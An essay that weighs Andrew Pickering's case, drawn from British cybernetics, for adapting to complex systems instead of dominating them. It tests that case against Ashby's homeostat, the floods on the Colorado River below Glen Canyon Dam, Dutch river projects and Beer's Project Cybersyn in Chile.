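# Andrew Pickering's case for adapting to complex systems instead of dominating them

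## What is the "other future" that Pickering finds in British cybernetics?

Andrew Pickering is a British sociologist and historian of science who argues that people would do better to adapt to complex systems than to try to dominate them. In an interview printed with his paper *The Science of the Unknowable* (2006), he recalled taking a doctorate in theoretical particle physics and leaving the field in the mid-1970s for the sociology of science. In *The Mangle of Practice* (1995) he described research as a long back and forth between scientists and the material world. In *Pickering's Cybernetics*, a 2025 talk to the Cybernetics Society, he said that in the late 1990s he got the idea that cybernetics was a radically different sort of science from physics, and that the writings of its post-war British founders drew him in.

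The American mathematician Norbert Wiener and his friends coined the word "cybernetics" in 1947, from the Greek for steersman. Wiener's 1948 book of that name combined feedback devices, early digital computing, information theory and a good deal of psychology. The best-known part is feedback, as when a thermostat senses the temperature, corrects it and senses it again. Pickering leaves most of this aside. In *The Cybernetic Brain: Sketches of Another Future* (2010) he follows four British figures, Grey Walter, a brain researcher who built small robot "tortoises"; Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist; Stafford Beer, a management consultant; and Gordon Pask, who designed interactive machines. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson and the psychiatrist R. D. Laing also get a chapter. According to Pickering, the group shared an unusual idea of the brain. Ashby wrote in 1948 that for a biologist the brain is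 "an acting machine", which takes in information and does something with it. Its special job is to get an animal through situations it has never met before.

The "other future" is Pickering's own construction from projects he selected. In the 2025 talk he said that his search for a common essence in the cyberneticians' writings had been a mistake, and that in retrospect he "made up my own story" of what they shared. None of them sets it out explicitly, so it has to be judged as Pickering's argument, whatever they themselves believed.

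### A science of getting along

The argument begins with Beer's 1959 definition of cybernetics as the science of "exceedingly complex systems", which included the brain, the firm and the economy. Such a system may be too intricate for anyone ever to understand fully, or it may keep changing, so that knowledge of it goes out of date. The second kind is more troublesome because old data can mislead. Beer compared the people who run most enterprises to drivers who speed down the motorway watching the rear-view mirror.

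Pickering concludes that cybernetics was a science of the unknowable. He admits that this sounds like a contradiction, and resolves it by saying that the science dealt with how to get along with unknowable systems. But "unknowable" is a stronger word than Beer's definition supports. Officials in a finance ministry know a great deal about their economy and are still surprised by it. Pickering could make the same argument by claiming only that knowledge of some systems stays incomplete and that the gaps matter, which is much easier to accept.

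Pickering's main example is the homeostat, a machine that Ashby built and demonstrated in 1948 as a model of the adaptive brain. Each unit took in an electric current and put one out through a needle dipping into a trough of water. A unit did nothing on its own. Ashby wired several together so that the output of each became an input to the others, and he set a limit for the current in each. While the current stayed within the limit, the unit kept its internal wiring. When the current crossed the limit, a relay tripped and a stepping switch moved one position, which changed the circuit's resistance or reversed its polarity. The new value came from a table of random numbers, so it was unrelated to the fault. If it failed to help, the switch moved again. Every change in one unit also altered the currents reaching the others and could push them over their limits. The switching stopped only when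 the units reached, by chance, a combination in which all the currents tended to zero and went back towards zero after a disturbance. Ashby called such a machine ultrastable.

The first homeostats had 25 internal settings each, so four together had 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations. Nobody had to work out which of these were stable, and no unit contained a model of its neighbours.

That is why Pickering calls the homeostat ontological theatre, his term for a device or project that acts out a view of what the world is like. (Ontology is the study of what exists and what it is like.) An orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, does the same for Newton's predictable heavens. Pickering also saw in the homeostat his "dance of agency", in which people act, things respond, and people adjust what they do next. Physicists do this when they work with difficult apparatus, but their finished theories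 leave this process out. Pickering told his interviewer that he had been giving entertaining talks about the cyberneticians for some time before he realised that the homeostat was a small engineering model of his own book. He may have found in cybernetics what he brought to it, but he is at least open about this and says that he has "gone native".

Ashby's homeostat is an imperfect emblem of an open future because, as Pickering himself mentions, it is a device for staying the same. Grey Walter mocked it as *Machina sopora*, a sleeping machine. Pask's Musicolour, from the early 1950s, is a better emblem. It turned a musician's playing into a light show, but its settings drifted during the performance, and it stopped responding to phrases that were repeated too often. The player then had to try something new, and the machine adjusted in turn, so the exchange produced novelty instead of going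 quiet as the homeostat does.

### The argument and its two conclusions

The last chapter of *The Cybernetic Brain*, from page 379, goes back over the projects under headings that include ontology, design and power, and ends by asking what they could be good for now. Beatrice Fazi, who reviewed the book in *Cybernetics in Action*, quotes its hope that grasping this other way of understanding our place in the world "can make a difference in how we go on". A compact version of the case comes from Pickering (2010), in the talk *Sketches of Another Future*. Laid out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

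1. The world is full of exceedingly complex systems, so it will always exceed what we know of it.
2. Plans that people draw up beforehand and impose on such a world tend to misfire, sometimes disastrously.
3. The cybernetic projects worked differently. In them people and things adjusted to each other as they went along.
4. Such projects can therefore serve as models for future practice, in fields as far apart as architecture and psychiatry.

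For the second step, Pickering borrows the philosopher Martin Heidegger's word "enframing", which means imposing preconceived human plans on the material world and on other people. Its opposite is poiesis, which Pickering described in 2010 as a responsive openness to what the world has to offer. By the time of his 2025 essay *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene*, he was also calling it "acting with" the world, which means finding out what a system tends to do and adjusting one's actions to fit. His examples there are mostly rivers, farms and fires.

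The second step of the argument does not follow from the first. A plan can succeed even if its makers know little about the wider system, and antibiotics are the standard example. The 2010 talk cites three disasters in support (the flooding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, the War on Terror and the banking collapse) but covers them all in half a sentence, so a listener has to take it on trust that enframing caused each one. The 2025 essay is stronger because it supplies a mechanism. Pickering takes from Bateson the point that our methods of control are tricks that work, but on a system we do not understand as a whole. The pesticide DDT killed insects, as intended, but also killed songbirds. Pickering calls such unintended effects of successful control "performative excess". The mechanism is real, and DDT illustrates it well, but it shows only that control has side effects. Whether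 these outweigh the benefits has to be settled case by case, and Pickering goes well beyond his examples when he writes that the horrors grow as our mastery grows.

The fourth step has a different problem. Several of the projects never worked or were never finished, so they can show that another way of doing things is conceivable but not that it works. Around 1960, Beer and Pask tried to put a pond in charge of a factory because ecosystems adapt and they wanted a manager that could adapt. Beer fed iron filings to water fleas so that magnets could carry signals to them, but the fleas excreted the iron into their water. Pickering remarks that the project failed because of the practical difficulty of getting ponds to care about us, not because of any flaw in principle. That is a fairly large concession. Of the more famous projects, Beer's work in Chile was ended by a coup, the reconfigurable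 Fun Palace in London was never built, and Laing's therapeutic commune at Kingsley Hall closed in 1970.

Pickering draws two conclusions, which need different amounts of support. The more modest one is that "alternatives are good". If the future is unknowable, a society with more approaches to building, management and the treatment of madness can adapt better to surprises. This conclusion requires only the first step and the fact that the projects existed, so even failed ones lend it some support. It also gives no reason to drop conventional engineering, which is one of the available approaches. But it doesn't help a society choose among alternatives, some of which are bad. One of the worst in the book is Ashby's, discussed below.

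The stronger conclusion is that enframing is itself a great danger and that poiesis should take over much of its current role. This requires the second step to hold and poiesis to do better where the two compete. Even so, Pickering says he does not imagine that we can or should give up enframing entirely. He wants a visible alternative that would limit its role and stop it from looking like the only natural way to behave. That is sensible, but it leaves open how large the role should be and who decides.

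### Does adaptation make anyone freer?

A philosophy of adaptation need not be gentle, as Ashby's work shows. In his symmetric set-ups, every unit could rewire itself in response to the rest. In the asymmetric ones, he fixed the wiring of one unit and left the others to adapt to it.

Ashby understood psychiatry as an asymmetric relationship in which the doctor stayed fixed and the patient had to go through one reconfiguration after another until reaching something like normality. To speed this up, he imagined a "Blitz therapy" of LSD, then hypnosis during the LSD, then electroconvulsive shock during the hypnosis. This treats the patient like a homeostat, with the shocks acting as the stepping switch and the doctor deciding when the reconfiguring can stop.

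Blitz therapy is consistent with the idea that people are exceedingly complex. The doctor needs no theory of the patient's mind, just as one homeostat needs no diagram of another. If anything, the doctor's ignorance is a reason to use the method, since a doctor who understood the patient could do something less crude. So someone could fully accept the first step of Pickering's argument and still treat patients brutally.

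Pickering says most of this himself. In the 2010 talk he says that the asymmetric version "could function as an ideology for all manner of status quos", and that this version was also Ashby's vision of war. Ashby could think symmetrically too. In social planning, for instance, he wanted planners and the people they planned for to adapt to each other. Pickering takes only this symmetric strand as his sketch of another future, so his politics depends on symmetry.

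The last chapter seems to derive the symmetry from the way the world is. Adrian Ivakhiv (2011), in his review *Ecology-ontology-politics (1)*, quotes Pickering's claim that symmetric cybernetics has "something inherently democratic" about it. Pickering holds that it commits people to respecting one another, simply because "the world is that way". But the world was that way for Ashby's patients too. Ivakhiv seems right to doubt that an ontology can ever determine a politics, and to add that this one deals more with how entities relate than with who counts as an entity.

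At a seminar in Aarhus in 2003, somebody put a similar objection to Pickering, suggesting that the ontology of becoming could be used to dominate others. He agreed, citing the American military's plans for "netcentric warfare", which had reminded him uncomfortably of Beer. There was, he said, "nothing magically good about this ontology". Asked what would make one outcome better than another, he replied that better is what emerges from the right kind of open experiment. Nobody at the start of the 1960s could have used a standard fixed in advance to predict that Jimi Hendrix's guitar would sound fantastic. This answer works for Hendrix's guitar, but a docile patient also emerges from Blitz therapy. To rule that result out, Pickering has to say that the experiment was of the wrong kind because one party could not answer back. That is true, but it is a moral judgement about how people should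 treat each other, and he has not derived it from the homeostat.

Unknowability may still lend some support to symmetry between doctor and patient. A doctor who cares about the patient and admits to not knowing what is best has a good reason to let the patient object, since objections are evidence. This is a decent argument, but it would not persuade a doctor who only wants a quiet ward.

Even a symmetrical relationship can turn out badly. Bateson explained schizophrenia by what he called double binds, which he likened to two homeostats settling into a shared, incapacitating equilibrium. Unequal resources can also cause failure. Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs at least as many possible states as whatever it is trying to control, so a unit with 25 settings might cope with its equal but fail against one with 50, even if the two are wired reciprocally. Adding units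 makes order harder to reach, because each one multiplies the possible combinations by 25, and twenty units already have about 9 × 10²⁷. In a 2022 interview, The Santiago Boys' *Andy Pickering*, Pickering explains that Ashby showed a large enough group of freely interacting parties would need longer than the age of the universe to reach any order. Beer inferred that somebody has to narrow the options, and his Viable System Model was one attempt to do it without a hierarchy.

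### Fazi's objection

Fazi admires the book but remains partly unconvinced by its "strict opposition between representation and performance". Pickering distinguishes a representational idiom, in which science makes maps of the world, from a performative one, in which people and things act on each other. Cybernetics is his model case of the performative idiom. Fazi answers that there is rationality in doing, and that one can take theory seriously without being a reductionist about knowledge. She suspects that computing would be especially awkward for the distinction, because a computational structure has both notational and executable layers. A program is both a readable text and something that runs. She also notes how little Pickering writes about computer science in the book.

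Pickering's best reply is that he never meant to abolish representation. In the 2003 interview he said, "The argument wasn't 'away with representation!'", and admitted that it was funny to have written a representational book against representation. He opposed treating knowledge as a self-contained activity, judged apart from what people do with it. He writes in *Brains, Selves and Spirituality in the History of Cybernetics* (2008) that the cyberneticians did not deny that brains think, but saw thinking as a revisable part of getting along in the world. He told Davenport (2021), in *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain*, that knowledge is "at most just a part" of getting along and that we never know what will work until we have tried it. The 2025 essay applies this to scientific models, which he treats as "revisable guides to seeing in the dark". It also cites Beer's view that plans should be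 "continuously aborting", meaning that managers should track how a plan performs and change or drop it when it goes wrong.

This answers the crude version of the objection, since Pickering has room for representations such as a map that its users keep correcting. Fazi's point about computing survives, because it concerns objects that are both representations and performances, and ranking one above the other does not tell us what to do with those. Pickering also repeatedly gives her support. In the same 2025 essay, he says that poiesis is, in a sense, "doing without science", but then has to make an exception for his own leading example, the restoration of the Colorado River, where scientists monitor and model the results. The homeostat doesn't help him here either. It contained no representations, but it also drew its next setting from a table of random numbers, however many times it had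 failed before. Anyone who hoped to manage a river that way would want to keep a record of what had failed.

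## Does acting with nature work where it has been tried?

Pickering's later work moves from cybernetic machines to rivers, farms and fires, where there are results to examine. *Acting with the World* (Pickering, 2025) presents flood control on the Mississippi, restoration on the Colorado, Dutch water engineering, Japanese "natural farming", Aboriginal burning and Amazonian shamanism as cases of people acting with nature. He needs these cases to support his earlier claim, in *Being in an environment* (Pickering, 2013), that working this way is "much less prone to a catastrophic darkside" than domination.

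His clearest small example, also from 2013, comes from James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*. A Japanese forest engineer wants to stop a valley from eroding. Without modeling the valley first, he builds one or two small dams and waits to see what the water, silt and plants do. Then he adds another dam, enlarges the first or builds side walls, and waits again. He still knows what he wants, and the passage compares his work to a chess game that ends with erosion in checkmate. Pickering describes it as "finding out how to control nature". So acting with nature may differ from dominating it more in procedure than in aim, and the question is how well the procedure works.

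### Why control often works

In a talk in London in 1967, Bateson described nature as a tangle of feedback loops that hold one another in check. Changing one part makes other parts grow or shrink, and the outcome depends on where the loops settle. Bateson concluded that "lineal control", in which people choose a cause and get the effect they calculated, was impossible in such a world. Pickering finds performative excess even in antibiotics, an apparent counterexample, because bacteria develop resistance. Those that survive the drug multiply, so using it gradually makes it less effective.

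Many things still do what people want for years. Pickering calls them "islands of stability", and his examples in the column *In our place* (2017) are cars, computers and power stations. He pictures a world that is always changing, but where people and things have in some places settled into a dependable arrangement. He accepts that people do command things on these islands, but they have to keep servicing and repairing the arrangement, and sometimes it fails anyway. In 2013 he had mentioned two such failures, Fukushima and an early bubble chamber (a particle detector) that exploded and killed someone.

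This makes his position more believable but also limits it. If control can hold for decades, the danger depends on the particular island, on how often control fails there and how badly. Pickering writes in the 2017 column that stability is "necessarily accompanied by performative excess", which is hard to accept as a general truth. A roof, another of his examples, keeps the rain out with no obvious disaster building up. Antibiotics do have a serious excess, but doctors can respond by prescribing fewer of them, tracking resistance and switching drugs, which are all ways of maintaining control.

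Mutual adjustment may never reach a stable arrangement. In *Islands of Stability*, Pickering (2014) took Ashby's finding that large groups of homeostats would practically never settle and applied it to politics. Members of the Occupy movement who wanted to build software for it were all free to have a say, and they could not agree on how to proceed or even on what Occupy was. At Kingsley Hall, Laing and his colleagues quarrelled over whether the commune needed a medical director. Pickering attributes such failures mainly to the number of people all reacting to one another, and only partly to awkward personalities. Many people sharing a river ought to have the same trouble.

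### Can one world work better than another?

Pickering's essay *The Ontological Turn: Taking Different Worlds Seriously* (2017) applies the idea of islands of stability to shamanism. The "ontological turn" is a movement in anthropology. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology's entry *Ontological turn, the*, its followers suggest that peoples may live in different worlds, where older anthropology spoke of different cultures or views of one world. Pickering sees a world as first of all something people do, so he can compare science and shamanism by the islands of stability that each is built around. Daoism, Zen and cybernetics interest him because they do not centre on such islands.

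Pickering's 2025 essay describes how Yanomami shamans in the Amazon use psychedelic drugs, among other techniques, to communicate with spirits called *xapiri*, which can help, harm or kill the shamans. This appeals to Pickering because the shaman is not in charge. From Chinese thought he takes *shi*, the tendency of a situation to go one way rather than another, and *wu wei*, which he reads as refraining from lineal control. A general who makes good enough use of the *shi* of the terrain does not need to fight. The Chinese ideas are easier to adopt than the belief in spirits, because a river engineer could use them without changing any belief about what exists.

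But if there are many worlds, each with its own standards, it is hard to see how anyone could judge between them. Parents choosing between a shaman and an antibiotic for a child's bacterial infection aren't helped by hearing that each works in its own world. Graeber's *Radical alterity is just another way of saying “reality”* criticizes a different anthropologist, Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, but its argument applies here too. Graeber wanted a realist view of what exists, combined with a broad tolerance of different theories about it. Bessire and Bond, in *Ontological anthropology and the deferral of critique*, add the political complaint that this kind of anthropology celebrates Native worlds while narrowing what researchers have to be concerned about.

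Pickering's best option is probably to adopt Vasantkumar's proposal, in *Not “multiple ontologies” but ontic capaciousness*, that there is a single world where many kinds of practice succeed. This suits someone who cares more about what people do than about what they believe. It also makes comparison possible, because two practices with the same purpose can be judged by how well they achieve it. The antibiotic is better at treating the infection, and the shaman may be better at something else. But Pickering would then have to drop the stronger talk of separate worlds and supply results. There are thirty years of results for the Colorado, but he offers none for shamanism.

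### The Colorado below Glen Canyon Dam

Glen Canyon Dam, completed in 1963, stands on the Colorado River in northern Arizona, upstream of the Grand Canyon. The river used to carry a great deal of sediment, which maintained the sandbars along its banks, but the dam now traps most of it. According to the U.S. Geological Survey's *High-Flow Experiments on the Colorado River*, the sandbars have also eroded because average daily flows rose and the dam's operators vary the flow during the day to generate power. *Evaluation of LTEMP sand management*, by the survey's Topping, Grams and colleagues (2026), puts the sand supply at less than 5% of what it was before the dam. The sandbars matter because people camp on them, fish live around them, and wind blows their sand over archaeological sites, protecting the sites from erosion.

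In 1983 heavy snowmelt filled the reservoir behind Glen Canyon Dam and forced operators into an emergency release that peaked at more than 90,000 cubic feet per second. The flood temporarily rebuilt sandbanks and habitats. Pickering treats this as the accidental lesson behind the Glen Canyon programme of adaptive management, in which managers repeatedly intervene, monitor the results and revise their approach. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Colorado River Eddy Sandbar Dynamics Data* lists deliberate floods in 1996, 2004, 2008, 2012, 2013 and 2014, and three more followed by the end of 2025. Operators release between 31,500 and 45,000 cubic feet per second (roughly 900 to 1,300 cubic metres) for a few days. These floods are much shorter than the average spring flood before the dam and, by the Survey's estimate, about half the size.

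The early floods surprised people. Pickering cites work by Lisa Asplen, who found that the water washed away valuable monitoring equipment and that some of the scientists had been wrong about the river. The most useful lesson was about timing. A flood only moves existing sand from the river bed to the banks, so a badly timed one just depletes the supply. The Paria River, which joins the Colorado below the dam, brings new sand after heavy rain, and in 2002 researchers recommended testing floods after the large deliveries. According to a presentation from the Bureau of Reclamation (2026), the federal agency that runs the dam, long periods of high flow in the late 1990s had scoured away about 12 million metric tons of sand, which the river has still not fully replaced.

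The history up to this point, including its surprises, fits Pickering's dance of agency well. But the managers could time the floods correctly only by measuring how much sand came in and went out. Nine floods in thirty years are also far too few for the trial and error a homeostat relies on. In *Modeled sand transport, sandbar volumes, and reservoir operations for the Colorado River*, Salter and Grams (2026) used numerical models to predict how different ways of running the dam would affect sandbars up to 2060, which nobody could find out by waiting. Science therefore has a larger role on the Colorado than the "ancillary, at most" one Pickering wants it to have in this sort of practice.

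Pickering writes that the programme "has been successful in restoring the Colorado ecosystem", though elsewhere in the essay he says "to a degree at least". His evidence is a 2019 web page on which, as he quotes it, the Bureau of Reclamation credits the floods with "rebuilding" and "maintaining" beaches and sandbars. The words "and maintaining" are in square brackets, so he seems to have added them himself, but maintaining the beaches and sandbars has been the problem.

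Topping and colleagues report that enough sand arrived to trigger a flood five times between 2012 and 2016. The operators staged four floods, and the sandbars generally gained more from them than they lost in between. Between 2017 and 2025 there were again five triggers but only two floods, and the sandbars generally lost more than they gained. Individual floods still enlarged the sandbars at about 60% of sites and caused net erosion at only about 10%. Yet under the current plan, sand at middle and high elevations has been declining in three of the five stretches of river. Some of the new sand from the Paria washed away because operators did not stage a flood in time. Topping and colleagues describe this pattern under the heading "Not following the experimental design", and they add that the lack of floods has hampered learning.

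Some of these figures are preliminary, and the two periods may have differed in other ways, such as how much water the dam had to release. The sandbars also look healthier over a longer period, as 61% of the sites measured since 1990 had gained sand by 2020. The most likely reading is that well-timed floods work, that the operators stopped staging them often enough, and that "restoring the ecosystem" overstates the results.

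The evidence from fish is also mixed. The Bureau of Reclamation (2026) reported that in February 2026 the humpback chub, a threatened native species, was doing well in both the Little Colorado River and the western Grand Canyon, while the rainbow trout fishery was in poor condition. The floods account for little of the chub's success. The low reservoir had made the water warmer, which sped up the chub's growth. But warm water also threatens the chub. When the reservoir drops, warm water from near the surface passes through the dam's generators and carries smallmouth bass with it (The Washington Times, 2026). The bass prey on chub and breed in the river once it stays above 60°F (about 16°C).

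Managers responded by mixing in cold water from deep in the reservoir. The Bureau of Reclamation (2025) reported that in 2024 this stopped that year's young bass from joining the population. But the cold water bypasses the turbines, and replacing the lost power cost $19 million in 2024 and $6.5 million in 2025, with an estimate of $25 million for 2026. The bureau decided against the releases in 2026 because of "significant hydropower generation concerns", according to an email obtained by the Associated Press (2026). That September, Walton (2026) reported in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems* that conditions had met the scientific thresholds for releases to benefit wildlife and recreation in the Grand Canyon, and that the administration had chosen not to make them.

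A defender of Pickering could argue, with some justification, that this is a failure of politics and doesn't show what happens when people do act with the river. But the programme's flexibility made it easy to decline. The 2016 decision governing the experiments, quoted in the Bureau of Reclamation's *LTEMP Experiments Update* (2026), called for a "responsive and flexible" approach. Officials can use that flexibility to do nothing, because someone with authority has to approve each flood, while the turbines earn money by default.

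The parties are also unequal. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Work Group Meeting* (2026) lists 25 seats, for federal agencies, tribes, seven states, power buyers, environmental groups, anglers and others. By Pickering's reasoning about homeostats, such a group might never settle, but it doesn't have to, because it only advises the Secretary of the Interior. This looks more like Ashby's asymmetric set-up than the symmetric one Pickering admires, since the dam itself is never in question and the fish, campers and sandbars do most of the adapting. The power buyers have adapted a little too, at a cost of $25.5 million over two summers.

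### Letting go in the Netherlands, and elsewhere

The Dutch Room for the River project shows how much depends on what people still control when they act with nature. Engineers moved dikes back and lowered floodplains at more than 30 places so that the Rhine and neighbouring rivers could spread out when they ran high. Pickering sees a shift from enframing towards poiesis, with farmers moving between the floodplain and farmhouses on raised platforms. The project supports his case, because giving land back to a river can be safer than raising the dike again. But the engineers kept control of the flood risk. They wanted the Rhine's branches to carry 16,000 cubic metres per second safely, up from 15,000, and they calculated beforehand how far each measure would lower the water.

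At the Oostvaardersplassen, a Dutch nature reserve on land reclaimed from the sea, managers introduced cattle, horses and deer and largely left them alone. Pickering calls this, "if only imperfectly", a surrender to nonhuman agency and the polar opposite of domination. The herds grew until there was too little food for them in winter, and a fence kept them from leaving. Around 3,000 animals died in the winter of 2017–18. Rangers shot most of them because they judged that the animals would otherwise starve. After a public outcry, the province of Flevoland limited the size of the herds.

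That is performative excess, and it came from giving up control. Pickering's account doesn't limit unintended effects to attempts at control, because an exceedingly complex system can surprise people who leave it alone as easily as people who try to control it. He could reasonably object that a fenced polder without wolves was not a fair test, but most land that anyone might rewild has some kind of boundary, with people living beyond it.

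The evidence for farming and fire is thinner. Masanobu Fukuoka, a Japanese farmer, spent years trying out ways of spreading straw, sowing overlapping crops and keeping off sparrows, until he had a routine that needed no ploughing, weeding or chemicals. Pickering's essay gives no yields and no comparison with neighbouring farms, so it shows only that one man found an island of stability. Aboriginal burning at least has a plausible mechanism, since frequent small fires use up the fuel that would feed a large one. Pickering adds that Aboriginal people used fire to encourage the plants and animals they wanted, and that this "restructured and maintained the entire landscape of Australia". If so, the burning was itself a form of control, on a scale that few dam builders have matched. The library journal *Choice* recommended Pickering's book to graduate students and faculty, and endorsements from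 two other academics praise its originality and writing, but none of these early notices discusses how well the methods worked.

In all these places, people also decided which results they wanted. Pickering describes the experimental floods as a way of finding out "what nature wants to do". The warm river below Glen Canyon Dam was on course to fill with bass, and the managers spent the $25.5 million to stop this because they preferred chub. They could learn from monitoring how to protect the chub, but not how much electricity to give up for the fish. The Bureau of Reclamation (2026) recorded that the programme's technical advisers, meeting in February 2026, recommended preparing for discussions about trade-offs among competing goals.

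## Does he romanticize cybernetics and neglect the politics of Cybersyn?

Critics of *The Cybernetic Brain* make two main complaints. They say Pickering romanticizes the cyberneticians and passes over where their parts, money and ambitions came from. They also say he neglects the politics of Project Cybersyn, Beer's attempt between 1971 and 1973 to help run Chile's nationalized industry under Salvador Allende. The first complaint is easier to answer.

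### Bomb parts, navy money and Hayek

Pickering plays down the fact that Ashby built the homeostat from four Royal Air Force bomb-control units. According to Goodwin, in *Is the Network a Brain?*, the historian of economics Philip Mirowski pointed out in a review that the US Office of Naval Research had funded Pask for fifteen years. He also accused Pickering of ignoring the computer, the emblem of the cybernetic outlook, and of refusing to discuss how close Beer was to the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek.

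Pickering told Davenport in 2021 that the military connection is "a sort of original sin for many people". He evidently doesn't think it taints later cyberneticians, and he is right about the homeostat, since a relay from a bomber works just as well in a model of the brain. *Transitional programme*, a review of a history of Cybersyn, gives him some support, arguing that critics have judged a whole varied field by the military funding of some American projects. Pask's fifteen years of navy funding are harder to reconcile with Pickering's account, because in the same interview he credits the British group's imagination to their being amateurs who answered to no institution. The funding need not have spoiled Pask's work, but it makes him a weaker example of an amateur.

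In the 2010 talk, Pickering made no apology for having "gone native". He said everyone can have their own history of cybernetics by picking out "your favourite bits, or the bits you loathe". That defence is good enough for a book of ideas, since an architect can borrow from Pask without caring who paid him, but not for a claim about where cybernetic ideas tend to lead, because the bits Pickering left out are also evidence for or against that claim. By 2025 he was granting that cybernetics "can be police-science", a view he had made a point of rebutting in the book.

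Pickering pays too little attention to the cyberneticians' ambition. They modelled everything from a single brain to the entire globe, which is odd for people who supposedly thought the world unknowable. Pickering would say that they expected to keep revising the models. But Beer was confident about how much he could reorganize, even if he was humble about what he knew. In October 1972 he aimed to transform all of Chile's industrial management within a year, and a month later he wrote that the whole idea had become a hundred times bigger.

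Mirowski's most damaging point is the comparison with Hayek. Hayek held that no planner could know enough to run an economy, and that prices let people adjust to one another without one. The first step of Pickering's argument is very close to this. Beer's early hope for a firm that would "grow and evolve like an organism or species", with no human intervention, would not have shocked Hayek either. Yet Goodwin found no mention of Hayek in the index or reference list of Pickering's book.

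Evgeny Morozov, who had reportedly called the book "awful", brought up Hayek in his 2022 interview with Pickering for The Santiago Boys. Pickering replied that a market isn't experimental because it is fixed and relies on a fixed picture of what people are like. He is half right, since the rules of a market are fairly stable and it responds only to wants that people can pay for. But firms in a market constantly try things whose results they can't foresee, which for Hayek was the point of competition. Believing in exceedingly complex systems doesn't settle whether to follow Hayek or Allende, just as it didn't stop Ashby from imagining Blitz therapy.

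### What can a short-lived project prove?

The charge of romanticism is stronger when it comes to results. At Kingsley Hall in London, in the second half of the 1960s, psychiatrists lived in a commune with artists, dancers and people whom others called mad. They prescribed no drugs or electroshock. They thought that psychosis might be an "inner voyage" from which a person could return in better shape, given enough support, and that living this way might change the psychiatrists too. The therapist Joe Berke played animal games of fighting and biting with Mary Barnes, whom Pickering calls the commune's "great success story". He doesn't say how many other residents got better or worse, or how they compared with patients in ordinary hospitals. After the house closed, similar communities continued for a while in north London. The association behind them still exists, but Pickering says its current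 members seem largely to regret their past.

The Fun Palace was never built. The theatre producer Joan Littlewood and her collaborators, including Pask, planned it in detail in the early 1960s as a large shed with movable parts. It would rearrange itself for sport, theatre or teaching, and when people settled into a routine, Pask's control system would get "bored" and do something else. Pickering told Davenport that the designers wanted an antidote to the "leisure problem", the fear that automation would leave people with nothing to do. Some also hoped that such a building would encourage new kinds of people, but Pickering says nobody tested this. The Pompidou Centre in Paris was modelled on it, but without the moving parts.

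Kingsley Hall showed that a group of people could live like this for a few years, but the Fun Palace is evidence only that capable designers took the idea seriously. Neither was viable by Beer's own definition, which requires a system "that survives" and can still learn and adapt.

Not every closure is fair evidence against the idea. A conventional hospital is backed by a health service, while Pickering points out that the second generation of cyberneticians had no jobs to go to and no obvious funding. In his 2025 talk he called the lack of a social basis "the great unsolved problem" of cybernetics. But jobs, funding and neighbours are part of the environment to which a project must adapt. If projects devoted to adaptation keep failing to adapt to them, those failures are some evidence against the idea, and Pickering tends to treat them as bad luck.

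### The Viable System Model

After the failure with the pond, Beer looked for a more practical model of adaptation and chose the human nervous system. His Viable System Model (VSM) divides an organization into five levels. The historian Eden Medina (2006), in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, explains how they would have applied to a Chilean state enterprise:

1. System 1 consists of the individual plants, which largely run themselves.
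2. System 2, which Beer compared to the spinal cord, carries figures about production between the plants and up to their director.
3. System 3 is the director of operations, who keeps the plants working together.
4. System 4 plans for the future. Very few Chilean state firms had such a level.
5. System 5 is the chief executive, who decides the overall direction and how much to produce.

The model is recursive, meaning each level has the same five-part structure. A factory is a viable system within an enterprise, which is a viable system within the nation's industry.

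Beer meant the levels to interact like Ashby's homeostats, through what Pickering calls "reciprocal vetoing". For example, the planners at level 4 might propose a new product, and the operations staff at level 3 might reply that the plants can't make it on the existing machines. The planners would then propose a cheaper version, and the exchange would continue until both sides could accept the result. Pickering says the same process was supposed to extend to the factory floor, and he describes Beer's vision as the antithesis of command and control.

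The rules for Chile were less symmetrical than that. When a figure fell outside its normal range, the software was to warn only the manager of the enterprise, who then had a fixed time to fix the problem. If he failed, the next level up would be told and could step in. Engineers chose the length of time for each firm, and Beer called this "designing freedom". The autonomy is real, and better than daily meddling by a ministry, but it lasts only until a deadline that someone else has set. Medina also reports that Beer expected some divisions to have to make sacrifices for others, and thought that only the top could resolve such conflicts. In those cases, the lower level seems to have little veto left.

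### What Beer's team built in Chile

Allende won the presidency in 1970 and wanted to reach socialism by legal and democratic means. By the end of 1971, his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. Fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year had been on the government's list, and workers sometimes seized factories against the president's wishes. The parties in his coalition divided the management jobs equally among themselves, whether or not they had competent people to fill them. In some plants, workers refused to listen to a manager from a rival party. In July 1971, Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, CORFO, who had read Beer's books, wrote to ask for his help.

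Allende told Beer that the system had to be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". The state computer company could spare time on only one mainframe, but the state telecommunications company had 400 unused telex machines, which sent typed messages over long distances. The machines were especially useful because, as Medina explains in *Project Cybersyn*, the United States had imposed an invisible financial blockade and Chile was running out of foreign currency for imports.

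The telex network linked firms to Santiago, and each firm sent its figures once a day. Programmers in London and Chile wrote software that detected unusual changes and predicted trends, using about five variables for each plant. One of these was "social unease", which they measured by the share of workers absent. A simulator of the whole economy never got beyond experiments. In late December 1972 the team finished a prototype of the operations room, with seven chairs and a ring of screens, but never put it into operation. By May 1973 the system at least partly covered 26.7% of the nationalized industries, and these earned half of the sector's revenue.

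Beer's claim of autonomy depended on notifying the managers concerned before CORFO received the results, but the daily routine left out this step. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that his office ran the numbers each afternoon and passed the results straight to CORFO.

Cybersyn's great success came in October 1972, when truck owners began a national strike against the government and shopkeepers, professionals and others joined. Flores set up an emergency centre, where staff handled about 2,000 telex messages a day reporting which roads were open and where fuel and materials were needed. One official credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks against 40,000 striking drivers. The government survived, and afterwards CORFO used the telexes to send the president a daily production report, with figures a few days old instead of six months old. The emergency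 centre was an impressive adaptation under pressure, but it was also a central command post that helped the government defeat a strike, and it did not need the five levels or any vetoing between them.

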